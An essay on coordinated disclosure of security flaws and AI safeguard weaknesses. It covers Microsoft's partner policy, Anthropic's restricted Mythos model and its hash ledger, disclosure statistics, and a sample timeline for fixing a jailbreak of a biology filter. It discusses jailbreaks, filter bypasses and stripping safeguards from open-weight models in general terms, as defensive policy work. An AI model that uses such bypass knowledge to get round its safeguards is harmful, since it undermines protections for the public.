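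A 2021 Chinese law requires companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. Microsoft no longer gives partners in countries with such laws sample attack code, only a general description. It first said they would receive the description together with the fixes, but its current rules allow six hours' notice. A partner could obey the Chinese law and still wait until the fixes were out to report a flaw, though nothing would prevent it from reporting at once.

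Hangzhou DPTech had joined the program and signed the same agreement as the other members, so neither vetting nor a contract was enough. An honest company may also have to report a flaw to its government. Asking about legal duties is useful because Microsoft can check the answer against published law, which is much easier than judging whether a company is trustworthy. AI companies could ask the same question before sharing a jailbreak.

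Giving each partner less information limits the damage when vetting fails. Turning a general description into an attack takes more skill and time than adapting sample code. But the restriction also delays protection for the customers of honest partners in China.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic went further and restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access and could use the model to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source code. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release.

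Anthropic immediately published the model's test scores, a general description of its abilities, and technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One of these flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model and the details of every unfixed flaw.

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code to check whether the text has changed. A public list of hashes, called the ledger, gives a little more information about each flaw as it moves towards publication. A hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious. The date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records, so the hash doesn't prove that date unless an outsider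 saved a copy of the list at the time.

AI companies could also use hashes for restricted evaluation results. A developer could commit to its findings before release, and an auditor could later check that nobody had rewritten them.

At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was changing the terms to let partners warn regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, within the norms of responsible disclosure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*). Under the original rule, a bank could have known about a flaw and been unable to tell a power company that ran the same program, which would have repeated the mistake made with the Kuala Lumpur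 photographs.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Fixing them was much harder. The next table covers the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. The May count is from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces it from Anthropic's website, and the November count is from Anthropic (2026).

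| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November its models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work, and the government's GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is meant to help coordinate repairs.

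In June, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, found ten entries in the ledger that had passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline with no details published. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later found 202 fixes in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Outsiders could catch these problems only because Anthropic had published the ledger, which is far more than most developers publish about restricted findings.

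Large companies coped better than volunteers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the US firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

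The number of flaws that attackers used did not change, so much of the fall in the share comes from dividing the same number by a much larger total. The study is better evidence that disclosing many more flaws did not help attackers much, at least in the first months, than that attacks fell. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the partners and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Mosk also couldn't see whether users had installed the fixes.

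Excluded companies got some indirect help. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

Anthropic relaxed the restriction in stages. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations. In August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers could have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs but could not give it other instructions. This is much like sending a description instead of sample code. In October, Anthropic replaced the closed list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

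It had little choice but to end the restriction eventually. In June it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Lbath and colleagues found that models with openly published weights could soon find and confirm flaws about as independently as the restricted ones. Withholding a capability mostly gives defenders more time, and they benefit only if they can finish their repairs before others develop it.

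### Findings that nobody can fix

In one way, a weakness in an AI model's filter suits coordinated disclosure better than a software flaw does. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the filter for every user at once, and attackers can't compare the old and new versions. A jump in attacks after a fix, like the one Arora and colleagues saw, is therefore less likely.

But if a company finds a weakness in its own filter and misses the deadline, no team like Project Zero will publish the flaw. The company may also wrongly believe it has fixed the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of software security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. A filter is probably harder to fix, because people can keep finding new ways to rephrase a blocked request.

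Disclosure deadlines work badly for biological threat models. No manufacturer can fix the weaknesses these models describe, so a deadline would pressure nobody. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can sometimes update their screening, but the rest of a route to a dangerous virus may stay usable for decades. The route could become more dangerous if a later AI model can help with a step that beginners currently fail.

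The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards with extra training, so keeping one jailbreak secret protects very little. Secrecy is more useful for an elicitation method that brings out an ability nobody else has noticed. Finding a weakness is most useful before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

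### Four ways to end a restriction

| Ending | How it works | Best use | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The holder publishes on a set day, whatever has happened | A flaw whose maker needs pressure | The flaw is still open on that day |
| Completed fix | The holder publishes after a repair and a short wait | A filter weakness in a model that runs on the developer's servers | The developer never finishes, or wrongly thinks it has |
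| Periodic review | Someone reconsiders the restriction every few months | Biological threat models and unusual elicitation methods | Reviewers renew it out of habit |
| Automatic declassification | Government records open after a long period unless an exemption applies | Historical accountability | It comes far too late to improve current safeguards |

The Frontier Model Forum combines the first two when it suggests sharing a weakness more widely after a fix or after a preset time, such as 12 months. The Forum gives 12 months only as an example and doesn't explain the choice. It is about four times as long as Project Zero allows, so it would put little pressure on a slow developer. But it could be much too short for a biological weakness that can still be exploited, although "more widely" can mean sharing with a few more experts rather than the public.

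Automatic declassification is designed for much longer periods. Under President Obama's 2009 order, an official who classifies something sets a date or event that ends the secrecy, usually within 25 years. Records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Agencies could therefore keep many of the most dangerous biological findings secret for longer, but even a harmless success rate might stay secret for decades. The official could instead choose an early event, such as the developer withdrawing the model.

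The effect of a periodic review depends heavily on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If restrictions continue by default, a busy reviewer will let them run indefinitely, but if they lapse by default, a missed meeting could release something dangerous. A filter weakness that has been fixed should become public unless someone gives a reason to wait. A biological threat model should stay restricted, but the reviewer should have to record a reason for each renewal, and the company could publish the number of renewals. The reviewer should also check whether scientists have since published the same information elsewhere, because the restriction may then no longer protect anything.

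### A timeline for a filter weakness

Suppose the developer in the invented trial with 200 beginners finds the wording that defeats its biology filter on day 0. It plans to offer the model through its own servers on day 45. Unlike the officials who handled the H5N1 papers, it has agreed on dates and names in advance:

| Day | Decision | Who decides | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
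| 0 | Which staff may see the wording, and who will fix the filter | Head of safeguards | By evening nobody can name the person responsible for the fix |
| 2 | Which other developers to warn | Head of safeguards | Two days later no named person has confirmed receiving the warning |
| 7 | Which government institute will hold a hash of the finding and the deadline | Head of external testing | Lawyers are still discussing it on day 14 |
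| 21 | Whether the fix works | Testers who did not write it | It blocks the original wording but not a paraphrase |
| 40 | Whether to release the model, delay it or switch off its answers on virology | Chief executive, with written advice from the head of safeguards | The launch date is the only reason for going ahead |
| 45 | What to say about the weakness in the model report | Editor of the report | The report calls the weakness fixed but gives no test results |
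| 92 | Whether to give other developers 14 more days | Head of safeguards | A developer asks for more time but has no date for its fix |
| 122 | How much technical detail to publish | Head of safeguards, with an outside biologist | The draft contains wording that still works on someone's model |
| 365 | Whether to lift the remaining restrictions | A reviewer who took no part in the earlier decisions | The reviewer renews them without trying the wording on current models |

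The developer warns its rivals on day 2, before it has its own fix, because their models are already on sale and its model is not. The rivals' 90 days run from then until day 92. These dates are only a starting point, and a company with a simple filter could move faster.

The hash lets someone outside the company enforce the deadline. If day 122 passes without a public account, the institute can report the delay without revealing the wording. The developer would have to agree to this on day 7, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can demand it.

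Between days 21 and 40 the developer could also pay outsiders to attack the repaired filter. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on an unreleased system. Paying outsiders would let more people learn about weaknesses, but they would be testing a model that the public can't yet use.

If the developer finds in its logs on day 60 that customers are using a version of the wording, it should switch to a seven-day deadline and tell its rivals the same day. It could also block all detailed virology answers until the new fix passes its tests, though some researchers would lose a useful tool for a week.

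If the developer planned to publish the model's weights on day 45, it would have to decide on day 40 whether the model was safe enough to release without a filter, because it could not fix the copies after publication.
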